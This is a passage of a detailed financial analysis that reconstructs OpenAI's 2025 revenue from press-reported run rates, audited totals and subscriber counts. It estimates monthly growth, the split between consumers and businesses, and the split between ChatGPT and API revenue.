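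The $20 billion difference is surprisingly large. If OpenAI keeps 20% of partner sales, customers would have to buy $25 billion a year through partners for the other 80% to equal $20 billion. OpenAI's share would then be $5 billion, or a tenth of its $50 billion. Microsoft's payments were only 2.3% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. A source told Semafor that gross counting would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate. Either sales through partners changed very quickly during 2026, or the $70 billion included something else.

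The dispute doesn't change the 2025 total of $13.07 billion, which is audited revenue for the full year. The dispute concerned one month's sales in 2026, scaled up to a year.

Gross reporting wouldn't have changed the growth by much either. If all of Microsoft's payments were a 20% share, it would have raised 2025 revenue by about $1.2 billion, to $14.3 billion. At the mid-2024 rate of $170 million a year, it would have raised 2024 revenue by about $0.7 billion, to $4.4 billion. Revenue would then have grown by about $9.9 billion instead of $9.37 billion, with the extra half a billion coming from Microsoft's sales.

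## Monthly revenue during 2025

OpenAI hasn't published monthly revenue, but dated figures from the company and the press are enough to estimate how sales grew during 2025. The estimate shows how much of the $9.37 billion increase came from growth OpenAI had already achieved by the end of 2024, and how much weight evidence from late 2025 deserves.

### The dated figures

Some of the figures come directly from OpenAI. Friar gave year-end run rates in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave two more figures on 31 March 2026, when it announced a $122 billion funding round. *OpenAI Can’t Get Enough Compute* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Friar also told the television channel CNBC that July 2025 was OpenAI's first month with $1 billion of revenue. In *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*, Willison quotes CNBC's report that gives the June 2025 run rate and a figure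 for 2024.

Journalists obtained other revenue figures from documents or unnamed sources. Reuters couldn't verify The Information's first-half figure at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI revenue hits $4.3 billion in first half of 2025, report says* (2025). The Information also reported the run rates cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Doubles Yearly Revenue to $12 Billion* (2025) and RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Epoch AI, which published *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), compiles public reports of this kind.

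| Period | Figure | Per month | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion a quarter | $0.33 billion | Revenue | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | About $5.5 billion | $0.46 billion | ARR | Willison, quoting CNBC |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $0.50 billion | ARR | Friar |
| January to June 2025 | About $4.3 billion | $0.72 billion on average | Six months of revenue | The Information |
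| Announced 9 June 2025 | $10 billion | $0.83 billion | ARR without Microsoft licensing or large one-time deals | SiliconANGLE |
| July 2025 | $1 billion | $1.0 billion | One month of revenue | Crouse |
| Reported 30 July 2025 | $12 billion | $1.0 billion | Annualised revenue | PYMNTS |
| By August 2025 | $13 billion | $1.08 billion | Annualised revenue | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Over $1.67 billion | ARR | Friar |
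| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | $1.78 billion | Annualised revenue | The Information |
| End of 2025 | $2 billion a month | $2.0 billion | Monthly revenue, source not given | Financial Times |
| End of February 2026 | Over $25 billion | Over $2.08 billion | Annualised revenue | RTÉ |
| 31 March 2026 | $2 billion a month | $2.0 billion | Revenue "now" | OpenAI |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $1.9 billion on average | Three months of revenue | The Decoder |

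The July milestone is fairly well supported, because Friar announced it and The Information had separately reported revenue of about $1 billion a month. The first-half figure is also supported by its agreement with the audited total for 2024. When the first-half figure was published, OpenAI was aiming for $13 billion for the full year, according to Cyprus Mail, which is almost exactly what its accounts later showed.

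OpenAI's figure of $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 looks too low. Friar put ARR at $2 billion at the end of 2023, or about $167 million a month. If revenue grew at a steady percentage from there to a run rate of between $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year later, it would have totalled between $3.6 billion and $3.8 billion in 2024, which is consistent with the $3.7 billion in the accounts. Revenue in the last quarter would have been about $1.3 billion. OpenAI probably rounded this down to $1 billion, which makes its later growth look faster.

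### Reconstructing the months

The simplest way to estimate monthly revenue is to assume that it grew by the same percentage every month. CNBC's $5.5 billion annual run rate works out to $0.46 billion in December 2024. To match the audited total for 2025, revenue would have had to grow by about 12.7% a month, to $1.93 billion in December 2025.

A second estimate assumes that revenue grew by the same dollar amount every month. Revenue was $4.3 billion in the first half, which leaves $8.77 billion of the audited total for the second half, so average monthly revenue rose from $0.72 billion to $1.46 billion. The midpoints of the two halves are six months apart, so revenue would have risen by about $124 million a month and reached $1.77 billion in December.

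| Month of 2025 | Steady percentage growth | Steady dollar growth |
|---|---|---|
| January | $0.52 billion | $0.41 billion |
| February | $0.58 billion | $0.53 billion |
| March | $0.66 billion | $0.65 billion |
| April | $0.74 billion | $0.78 billion |
| May | $0.84 billion | $0.90 billion |
| June | $0.94 billion | $1.03 billion |
| July | $1.06 billion | $1.15 billion |
| August | $1.20 billion | $1.28 billion |
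| September | $1.35 billion | $1.40 billion |
| October | $1.52 billion | $1.52 billion |
| November | $1.72 billion | $1.65 billion |
| December | $1.93 billion | $1.77 billion |

Steady percentage growth fits the first seven months of 2025 well. Calculated from only the starting run rate and the audited total, revenue for the first half comes to $4.3 billion, the same amount The Information reported. The calculated revenue for May is equivalent to a run rate of $10 billion, the figure OpenAI announced on 9 June, when May was the latest full month. July is the first month above $1 billion in this calculation.

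Growth by the same dollar amount each month fits less well. January's revenue would then have been lower than December 2024's, and OpenAI would have passed $1 billion in monthly revenue in June, a month before Friar said it did.

Two reports from 2026 help check these estimates. First-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion was triple the figure a year earlier, according to The Decoder. Steady percentage growth puts revenue in the first quarter of 2025 at $1.76 billion, a 3.2-fold increase, while steady dollar growth implies a 3.6-fold increase, which is hard to describe as tripling. Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The ratio is 2.8 with steady percentage growth and 2.6 with steady dollar growth.

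The monthly growth rate needed to reach the audited total depends a little on revenue in December 2024. If that was already $0.50 billion, as Friar's $6 billion run rate implies, growth of 11.5% a month would be enough. Revenue in December 2025 would then be $1.85 billion, but the first half of the year would come to almost $4.5 billion, more than The Information reported.

Both estimates spread growth evenly, but actual revenue surely grew less smoothly. The estimates therefore can't show whether a new model or plan caused a jump in sales. They are more useful for totals over longer periods, where errors in individual months partly cancel out.

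About a fifth of the $9.37 billion increase came from growth that OpenAI had achieved by December 2024. If sales had stayed at that month's level of $0.46 billion throughout 2025, revenue for the year would have been $5.5 billion, or $1.8 billion more than in 2024. The other $7.5 billion or so came from further growth in monthly sales during 2025. Customers who joined in 2024 may have contributed to that growth by upgrading to Pro or using the API more.

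OpenAI earned about two thirds of its 2025 revenue in the second half of the year. An estimate of what a product contributed to the year's revenue should therefore give the product's share of second-half sales about twice as much weight as its share of first-half sales.

### The claim of $2 billion a month

The Financial Times wrote in June 2026 that OpenAI had monthly revenue of $2 billion by the end of 2025, up from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. The article gives no source for the monthly figure, which readers could easily mistake for an audited one because it comes straight after the audited revenue total.

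The sentence closely resembles OpenAI's announcement of 31 March 2026, in which the company wrote that it had made $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024 and was "now" making $2 billion a month. Both unusually compare a quarterly figure with a monthly one, then describe the growth as exceptional. But "now" in the announcement meant March 2026, three months after the date in the newspaper.

The Financial Times may have taken the numbers from OpenAI's announcement and got the date wrong, or it may have had its own source for December, perhaps one of the people who confirmed the accounts. Public information doesn't show where the figure came from.

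Other evidence suggests that $2 billion is a little high for December. It would mean a run rate of $24 billion, and Friar would probably have given that figure in January instead of "$20B+". The Information, citing two sources, reported a more exact run rate of $21.4 billion, or $1.78 billion a month. If OpenAI calculated that rate by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, revenue for the 31 days of December would have been $1.82 billion.

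The newspaper's comparison also implies that monthly revenue grew sixfold in a year, because $1 billion a quarter is $0.33 billion a month. The year-end run rates imply three- to fourfold growth. Most of the discrepancy comes from the low starting figure.

The audited accounts are consistent with revenue of $2 billion in December. If monthly revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $1 billion in July to $2 billion in December, the second half would total $8.7 billion, almost exactly the amount needed to reach the audited total for the year. But the December figure is hard to reconcile with the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue averaged only $1.9 billion a month.

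For each possible December figure, it is possible to calculate the steady monthly growth that would produce $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026:

| December 2025 revenue | Where the figure comes from | Monthly growth needed in early 2026 | Resulting March 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.67 billion | A run rate of exactly $20 billion | 6.6% | $2.02 billion |
| $1.77 billion | Steady dollar growth in 2025 | 3.6% | $1.97 billion |
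| $1.93 billion | Steady percentage growth in 2025 | −0.8% | $1.89 billion |
| $2.00 billion | Financial Times | −2.5% | $1.85 billion |

If December's revenue was $2 billion, OpenAI's daily revenue fell slightly in early 2026, from $64.5 million in December to an average of $63.3 million in the first quarter. The drop looks larger in monthly revenue because the first quarter has only 90 days and OpenAI earns subscription revenue by the day. Even so, the drop would have happened while OpenAI was announcing exceptional growth.

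If OpenAI's revenue was $1.93 billion in December, its daily revenue was almost the same in the first quarter of 2026. That is possible, since The Information later described the months before the summer of 2026 as a period of slower growth, but it would be surprising for growth to stop abruptly after a year at over 12% a month. More likely, growth had already begun to slow in late 2025 and December's revenue was a little below $1.93 billion.

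With a figure of $1.67 billion, revenue for the second half of 2025 could reach $8.77 billion only if monthly revenue rose very quickly in August and September and then hardly at all. Getting $1.67 billion also requires reading Friar's "$20B+" as exactly $20 billion.

### What the run rates add up to

The announced run rates imply monthly revenue of $0.46 billion in December 2024, $0.83 billion in May 2025, $1.0 billion in July and $1.78 billion in December. If it grew at a steady percentage rate between those months, the 2025 total would be about $12.4 billion, roughly $0.7 billion less than the audited figure.

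A gap like this would be expected if the later run rates excluded Microsoft's payments and large one-time deals, as the June run rate did. Microsoft's $303 million would explain part of the gap. The remaining $0.4 billion or so could easily be part of SoftBank's $867 million, if OpenAI treated some of that work as a one-time deal. Nearly all of the gap falls in the second half of the year, when it averages about $0.1 billion a month. Adding that to $1.78 billion gives December revenue of almost $1.9 billion.

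The evidence puts OpenAI's revenue in December 2025 at between about $1.75 billion and $1.95 billion. If it was $1.75 billion, sales grew by around 4% a month in early 2026. If it was $1.95 billion, they didn't grow at all. A figure of $1.85 billion implies growth of just over 1% a month. The Financial Times' $2 billion is a reasonable rounding of any figure in this range, but multiplying it by twelve or using it to calculate growth would exaggerate OpenAI's sales.

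The run rates reported in early 2026 are harder to reconcile with the quarterly total. A rise from $21.4 billion at the end of December to $25 billion at the end of February implies revenue of about $1.93 billion in January and $2.08 billion in February. That would leave only $1.69 billion for March, almost a fifth less than in February, which is unlikely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $30 billion by the time journalists reported the first-quarter results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*.

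If OpenAI calculated the run rate by multiplying four weeks' revenue by thirteen, February's revenue would be $1.92 billion, which would explain only part of the gap. The run rate may also have included sales that OpenAI would recognise as revenue only later, or the quarterly figure may have excluded some revenue.

Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, a guide to the group's database, says that individual figures of this kind aren't completely reliable. OpenAI's run rates can therefore help check the accounts but can't replace them.

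### Revenue while GPT-5 was the leading model

In a study of whether AI models pay for themselves, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue between 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and 11 December, when it released GPT-5.2. The estimate covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including the API and access to older models, so it doesn't measure how much revenue GPT-5 alone brought in.

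Epoch AI estimated an average of almost $1.5 billion a month by assuming steady percentage growth from July, which Friar said was OpenAI's first $1 billion month, to an annualized run rate of over $20 billion at the end of the year. This is slightly high, since growth from exactly $1.0 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December would give about $5.6 billion for the period. But both starting figures were minimums, so the true total was probably higher.

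The two monthly reconstructions support Epoch AI's result. Both give about $6.2 billion for the same 127 days, although they differ by $160 million for December. By this estimate, OpenAI earned nearly half its 2025 revenue in about a third of the year.

In October 2025, Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to OpenAI's reported run rates and found that they had been growing 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023. Continuing at that pace from $13 billion at the start of August gives $21.1 billion by the end of December, close to the $21.4 billion that The Information later reported. The public figures don't suggest a sudden change in growth after GPT-5's release.

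### Did revenue follow computing capacity?

To explain the growth, Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", the computing power it can use. She measured compute by how much electricity OpenAI's data centres can draw, in gigawatts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | About 1.9 GW |
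| ARR | $2 billion | $6 billion | Over $20 billion |
| ARR per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | About $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue and capacity grew at similar rates even when measured with audited revenue instead of run rates. Between 2024 and 2025, audited revenue grew 3.5-fold and capacity grew 3.2-fold. But Friar gave only three yearly figures, and any two quantities that roughly triple each year will appear to track each other, whether or not one causes the other. Monthly capacity figures would allow a better test, because they would show whether sales rose soon after new data centres opened, but OpenAI hasn't published any.

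A lack of computing power may have held back sales. Friar told CNBC in August 2025 that OpenAI was struggling to find enough to meet "voracious" demand, Crouse reported. If OpenAI was limiting customers' use of its models, more computing power would have let it sell more API access and offer subscribers better service. Friar believes it would have brought faster growth in all three years.

But only about a fifth to a quarter of OpenAI's computing power serves paying customers, based on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI assumed that about 40% goes to running models and the rest to research, and estimated that free users account for 40% to 50% of the cost of running models. OpenAI could have served more paying customers by moving computing power away from research or free users, so a shortage of it didn't put a fixed limit on revenue.

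Higher revenue also helps OpenAI, which rents most of its computing power, to pay for more of it and to persuade investors to fund the rest. Friar writes that revenue pays for the next wave of computing power and that usage sometimes grows before capacity does. Better models could raise both revenue and capacity, by attracting customers and giving OpenAI a reason to rent more servers.

Anthropic's growth shows that the relationship between computing power and revenue isn't fixed. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Its revenue was also much lower at the end of that year, at an annual rate of $9 billion, which is consistent with Friar's claim. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s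 revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Reducing Anthropic's total by 8% to allow for its gross reporting would still leave $10.7 billion.

Anthropic's lead in revenue could partly reflect new computing capacity, which it was also adding faster than OpenAI. Its spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Computing spending that grows fourfold a year would only a little more than double in that time. The paper suggests that the surge came from coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks, becoming good enough for wide use.

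This comparison shows that a company's revenue from the same amount of computing power can change greatly when its models improve. Friar's account of OpenAI in 2025 could still be right, since demand may well have exceeded what the company could supply. Some of OpenAI's $9.37 billion increase probably depended on new capacity, but the three yearly figures don't show how much, or which products that capacity helped to sell.

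OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, when its run rate reached about $50 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Straits Times credited the faster growth to competitive new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents.

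## How revenue divided between consumers and businesses

Consumers probably supplied more than half of OpenAI's $9.37 billion revenue increase. This estimate comes from multiplying the audited revenue totals by the consumer and business percentages that OpenAI's executives have given several times since 2024. Those percentages are rounded, and most describe a single moment rather than a full year.

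### The shares OpenAI has given

Friar said in a television interview on 28 October 2024 that roughly 75% of OpenAI's business came from consumer subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says 75% of Its Revenue Comes From Paying Consumers* (2024). In April 2026, she told O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*, that businesses had provided about 20% of revenue when she joined in 2024, which implies a slightly higher consumer share.

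In September 2025, an OpenAI executive said roughly 70% of revenue came from consumers and 30% from enterprises, according to Business Insider's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. The same list of figures includes fourfold revenue growth in 2025, but revenue grew 3.5-fold, so the 70% may be just as rough.

The Financial Times also reported a 70% consumer share in October 2025. *OpenAI has five years to turn $13 billion into $1 trillion* (Loizos, 2025) and *OpenAI Hits $13B Revenue, Fueled by Consumer Subscriptions* (Global Trade Magazine, 2025) repeated the figure without naming the newspaper's source. The 70% could be the September figure again.

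"We entered the year at 60-40," Friar told shareholders in August 2026, describing the split between consumers and businesses, according to a person at the meeting cited by The Next Web. This figure for the end of 2025 is second-hand, but OpenAI's own statements make it plausible. Dresser (2026), then its chief revenue officer, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* on 8 April that enterprise customers provided more than 40% of revenue, and Friar gave O'Brien the same 40% figure about a week later.

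Both expected business revenue to catch up with consumer revenue by the end of 2026. It did so by the middle of the year, Friar said at a conference that September, according to *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* (Hu, 2026). The AI Corner also quotes her describing revenue as "about 50-50". In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses provided more than half of revenue, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026).

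Where a speaker gave only one of the two shares, the table fills in the other by subtraction.

| Period | Consumers | Businesses | Speaker | How the figure became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friar's arrival in 2024 | About 80% | About 20% | Friar, looking back | Interview in April 2026 |
| October 2024 | About 75% | About 25% | Friar | Television interview |
| September 2025 | About 70% | About 30% | OpenAI executive | Press report of a conference |
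| October 2025 | 70% | 30% | Unknown | Financial Times, repeated by other outlets |
| Start of 2026 | 60% | 40% | Friar, looking back | Second-hand, from a person at a shareholder meeting |
| April 2026 | Under 60% | Over 40% | Dresser | OpenAI's website |
| Middle of 2026 | About 50% | About 50% | Friar | Press report of a conference |
| August 2026 | Under 50% | Over 50% | Friar | Second-hand, from a person at a shareholder meeting |
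| November 2026 | Under 50% | Over 50% | Brockman | Press report of public remarks |

Friar's growth figures for the summer of 2026 fit these shares. Hu reported that enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, while total annualised revenue rose 20%. If consumers and businesses each provided half of revenue in June, businesses provided 55% in July, and consumer revenue grew by only 8%. The Next Web describes the 32% as growth in business customers, but this is probably a mistake for growth in revenue from them. Sacra's *OpenAI* reports that by mid-August, enterprise revenue had grown 50% since the start of the quarter and total revenue 35%, which would give businesses about 56% if the quarter began with an even split.

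These later shares don't reflect 2025 well. If that year's revenue had been split evenly, consumers would have accounted for only 40% of the increase and businesses would have been the main source of growth, but the shares from 2025 contradict this.

In the September 2026 article that put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, Mills also wrote that OpenAI added more consumer revenue that quarter than in all of 2025. This could have set an upper limit on consumer growth in 2025, but it's unclear what the comparison measures. Annualised consumer revenue rose by about $8.3 billion in 2025, from 75% of $6 billion to 60% of $21.4 billion. Growth of 70% to almost $70 billion means that total annualised revenue was about $41 billion at the start of the third quarter of 2026. If half of that came from businesses, and business revenue then doubled, consumer revenue grew by a little over $8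 billion, about as much as in 2025. The claim is therefore plausible, but the figures are too rough to confirm it, especially as the $70 billion wasn't calculated by OpenAI's usual method.

### The consumer share for the whole of 2025

If consumers' share of revenue was falling during 2025 and reached 60% only at the end, their share for the whole year must have been higher than 60%. The midpoint between 75% and 60% would be too high an estimate, because OpenAI earned about two thirds of its revenue in the second half of the year, when the consumer share was lower.

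The consumer share of 2025 revenue can be calculated by weighting each month by its estimated revenue. If the consumer share fell in a straight line from 75% in late October 2024 to 60% at the end of 2025, and revenue grew at a steady percentage rate, consumers provided 65% of the year's revenue. If the share was still 70% in early September and then dropped quickly, they provided 68%.

The second path requires business revenue to have grown sharply between September and December. OpenAI's total revenue was about $1.35 billion in September and perhaps $1.85 billion in December. If the business share rose from 30% to 40%, monthly business revenue grew 83% in those three months, from about $0.41 billion to $0.74 billion, while consumer revenue grew 17%. Business revenue has since grown even faster. If the two shares were rounded from 33% and 37%, however, business revenue would have grown only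 54%.

The executive at the Goldman Sachs conference may also have used an older figure, perhaps from the first half of the year. That would support the straight line and an average near 65%. But the business share was only a little above 40% in April 2026, so it may have been slightly under 40% in January, which would raise the consumer average for 2025.

It is also unclear whether the 70% consumer share in the Financial Times's October report covered the full year or a single month, because $13 billion was both OpenAI's expected revenue for the year and its run rate in August. Even a full-year forecast made in October would have missed a late shift towards businesses.

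### Consumers' part of the increase

Consumers provided 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024, or $2.78 billion, and businesses provided $0.93 billion. Each group's share of the $9.37 billion increase is its 2025 revenue minus its 2024 revenue.

| Consumer share of 2025 revenue | Consumer revenue in 2025 | Increase from consumers | Increase from businesses | Consumers' part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
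| 70% | $9.1 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.0 billion | 68% |
| 65% | $8.5 billion | $5.7 billion | $3.6 billion | 61% |
| 60% | $7.8 billion | $5.1 billion | $4.3 billion | 54% |

With the weighted averages of 65% and 68%, consumers account for $5.7 billion to $6.1 billion of the increase, or 61% to 65%. The 60% row is a lower limit because it applies the year-end customer mix to the whole year.

Changing consumers' share of 2024 revenue by five percentage points changes their share of the increase by two points, while the same change to their 2025 share changes it by seven. Assuming a 65% share in 2025, Friar's later recollection that consumers made up 80% of revenue in 2024 would lower their contribution to the increase to $5.5 billion, or 59%. A 2024 share of 68% would raise it to $6.0 billion, or 64%.

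The executives may have calculated customer shares from run rates, which exclude Microsoft's licensing payments and large one-time deals. If so, the percentages apply to about $3.5 billion of revenue in 2024 and about $12.4 billion in 2025, rather than the full $13.07 billion. The excluded revenue came from other companies, so all of it counts as business revenue. With consumer shares of 75% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, consumers would then account for $5.4 billion, or 58%, of the total revenue increase.

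Businesses supplied most of the increase only if several unlikely assumptions all hold. Consumers would have to account for less than 57% of the full audited total for 2025, which is below Friar's figure for the end of the year. Allowing for the excluded revenue and assuming a 60% consumer share all year brings consumers down to 51% of the increase. Also assuming an 80% share in 2024 brings them to 49%.

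### ChatGPT and the API

OpenAI expected 2024 revenue of $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology, according to documents described in The New York Times' *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (2024).

The two amounts were forecasts, but they should be close to the actual figures. The documents already included revenue for August, so OpenAI had to predict only the last few months, and their sum of $3.7 billion matches the audited total. The $1 billion is probably mostly API revenue and may include Microsoft's payments.

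The $1 billion figure for the API in 2024 may be slightly low. The API had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by March 2024, triple its level in mid-2023, according to The Information. If it kept growing, it earned more than $1 billion over the year, so ChatGPT earned less than $2.7 billion.

Sacra's *OpenAI's Early ChatGPT Monetization Strategy* estimates that ChatGPT provided about 73% of 2025 revenue and the API 27%. Those shares of the audited total are $9.5 billion and $3.5 billion. On that basis, ChatGPT would have supplied $6.8 billion of the increase from 2024 and the API $2.5 billion.

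Sacra's 73% estimate for 2025 matches the split OpenAI expected for 2024, $2.7 billion out of $3.7 billion. The mix of products could have stayed the same while revenue more than tripled. But Sacra gives no calculation and may have reused an old split, in which case its estimate would add no new information about 2025.

OpenAI's own forecasts point to a smaller API business and count agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, separately. An early forecast for 2025 put revenue at about $8 billion from ChatGPT, $2 billion from the API and $3 billion from agents, according to The Decoder. By the third quarter, OpenAI expected about $10 billion from ChatGPT, still $2 billion from the API and only $1 billion from agents, The Decoder later reported. Both sets of figures came from The Information.

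| | 2024 | 2025, Sacra | 2025, early forecast | 2025, later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $2.7 billion | $9.5 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| API | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Agents | None listed | None listed | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Increase from ChatGPT | | $6.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| ChatGPT's part of the $9.37 billion | | 73% | 57% | 78% |

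The total barely changed between the two forecasts because ChatGPT made up for the shortfall in agents. Muppidi's *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029* reports that ChatGPT's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected half a year earlier. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reports that OpenAI cut its five-year forecasts by $5 billion for the API and $26 billion for agents.

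The later forecast deserves more weight than Sacra's estimate because OpenAI made it when more than half of the year's results were available. But it gives each product's revenue only to the nearest billion, which leaves a large margin of error for the API, and it came before the business share rose towards 40%. The API may have earned more in the last months of the year than OpenAI expected.

It's also unclear what OpenAI counted as agents. Some agents were part of ChatGPT subscriptions, while others may have been custom systems for large customers. The forecast of about $1 billion is close to SoftBank's $867 million, and SoftBank bought custom systems, but no public document connects the two numbers.

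### What remains for workplace plans

Taking 65% as the consumer share for 2025 and using Sacra's split, the two ways of dividing the increase give these results:

| Division | Larger part | Smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| By customer | Consumers, $5.7 billion | Businesses, $3.6 billion |
| By product | ChatGPT, $6.8 billion | API, $2.5 billion |

ChatGPT contributed $1.1 billion more than consumers did, and businesses contributed $1.1 billion more than the API did, because workplace ChatGPT plans count as both ChatGPT and business revenue.

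The $1.1 billion can't be quite right, because the figures for 2024 contradict each other. Individuals can't have provided 75% of revenue if ChatGPT as a whole provided 73%, since workplace revenue would then have been about minus $75 million. OpenAI had a million paid workplace users by September 2024, according to Bloomberg, and at $25 a month each they would have brought in $300 million a year.

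Friar may have meant all ChatGPT subscriptions when she spoke of consumers, or she may have rounded up. Her recollection that businesses provided 20% is even harder to accept, because the API alone provided about 27% of the year's revenue. She may have counted only large companies, not the independent developers and small firms that use the API.

The conflict would be resolved if workplace revenue was around $0.2 billion in 2024, which is plausible because OpenAI had fewer than a million paid workplace users for much of the year. Consumers would then have provided $2.5 billion, or 68% of the total.

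Estimated workplace revenue for 2025 depends on the consumer share and the API estimate. The last column below treats agents as business revenue separate from workplace plans and the API.

| Consumer share of 2025 revenue | Business revenue | Workplace plans, using Sacra's API share | Workplace plans, using OpenAI's later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $3.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
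| 65% | $4.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 60% | $5.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.2 billion |

The lowest estimate of revenue from seats, $0.4 billion, is implausible. It equals only 1.3 million seats at $25 a month for the whole year, and Business Insider reported that OpenAI had about 5 million by September. So either consumers provided less than 70% of the year's revenue or the API provided less than 27%, and probably both are true.

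With a 65% consumer share, a reasonable three-way division looks like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Part of the $9.37 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT plans | $2.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $6.0 billion | About 64% |
| Workplace ChatGPT plans | $0.2 billion | $1.0–1.6 billion | $0.8–1.4 billion | 9–15% |
| API and agents | $1.0 billion | $3.0–3.5 billion | $2.0–2.5 billion | 21–27% |

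A higher figure for workplace plans means a lower one for the API, because the two must add up to business revenue. The ranges for both reflect only the difference between Sacra's figures and OpenAI's forecast. A different consumer share would change all three rows. If the share was 68%, for example, personal plans would have supplied about $6.4 billion of the increase, leaving $0.4 billion less for workplace plans, the API and agents.

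### The largest contributor and the fastest grower

Consumers accounted for more of the increase, but business revenue grew faster. Consumers provided 75% of revenue in 2024 and 65% in 2025. At those shares, consumer revenue tripled, while business revenue grew almost fivefold, from $0.93 billion to $4.6 billion. Businesses added less revenue than consumers because they started from a third as much.

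The growth rate of business revenue is far less certain than its increase in dollars. If businesses provided 32% of revenue in 2024 instead of 25%, their revenue grew 3.9-fold instead of 4.9-fold. If they provided only 20%, it grew more than sixfold. Across that range of shares, the increase varies only from $3.4 billion to $3.8 billion.

Workplace plans added the fewest dollars but probably grew fastest in percentage terms, from about $0.2 billion to between five and eight times that. The API's growth is harder to judge because the two available figures differ. Its revenue rose about 3.5-fold by Sacra's estimate, the same as OpenAI's total, but only doubled in OpenAI's later forecast, which would make it the slowest-growing of the three.

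## Evidence from ChatGPT subscribers and their payments

Multiplying the number of ChatGPT subscribers by the prices they paid gives consumer revenue of $7 billion to $8 billion in 2025. This estimate doesn't depend on the percentages OpenAI's executives gave, and it is somewhat lower than the $8.5 billion implied by a 65% share. Consumer revenue grew mainly because more people subscribed, since the average payment rose only slightly.

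### Users and subscribers

ChatGPT reached 300 million weekly users in 2024, according to *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Its paid subscribers grew from 15.5 million at the end of that year to 20 million about three months later, according to The Information's *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%—in Just Three Months*, which got the second number from an OpenAI spokesperson. By then, more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, The American Bazaar reported.

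In July 2025, about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid for Plus or Pro, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* (2025). In October, Global Trade Magazine also reported that 5% of users paid, out of 800 million. Zitron's *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (2026) cites internal OpenAI figures for 2025 of 44 million Plus and 3 million Go subscribers. These are probably year-end numbers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced more than 50 million consumer subscribers and listed 9 million paying business users separately.

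| Date | Weekly users | Paying subscribers | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 300 million | 15.5 million | 5.2% |
| About 1 April 2025 | Over 500 million | 20 million | 4.0% |
| July 2025 | About 700 million | About 35 million | 5% |
| October 2025 | 800 million | About 40 million | 5% |
| End of 2025 | Not published | About 47 million | Unknown |
| 27 February 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 50 million | About 5.6% |

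Users and subscribers both roughly tripled over these 14 months, and the share of users who paid stayed close to 5%. OpenAI therefore gained subscribers mostly by attracting more users.

The counts are rough. If the true share in October was between 4.5% and 5.5%, there were 36 million to 44 million subscribers. The two earliest counts may also include some workplace seats. *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe* (Edwards, 2025) still gave the old count of 20 million in October, when there were about twice as many subscribers.

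### From subscribers to revenue

Linear interpolation between the subscriber counts gives an average of about 31 million subscribers during 2025. If all of them had paid the Plus price of $20 a month, they would have paid $7.4 billion over the year, but some paid more and others paid less.

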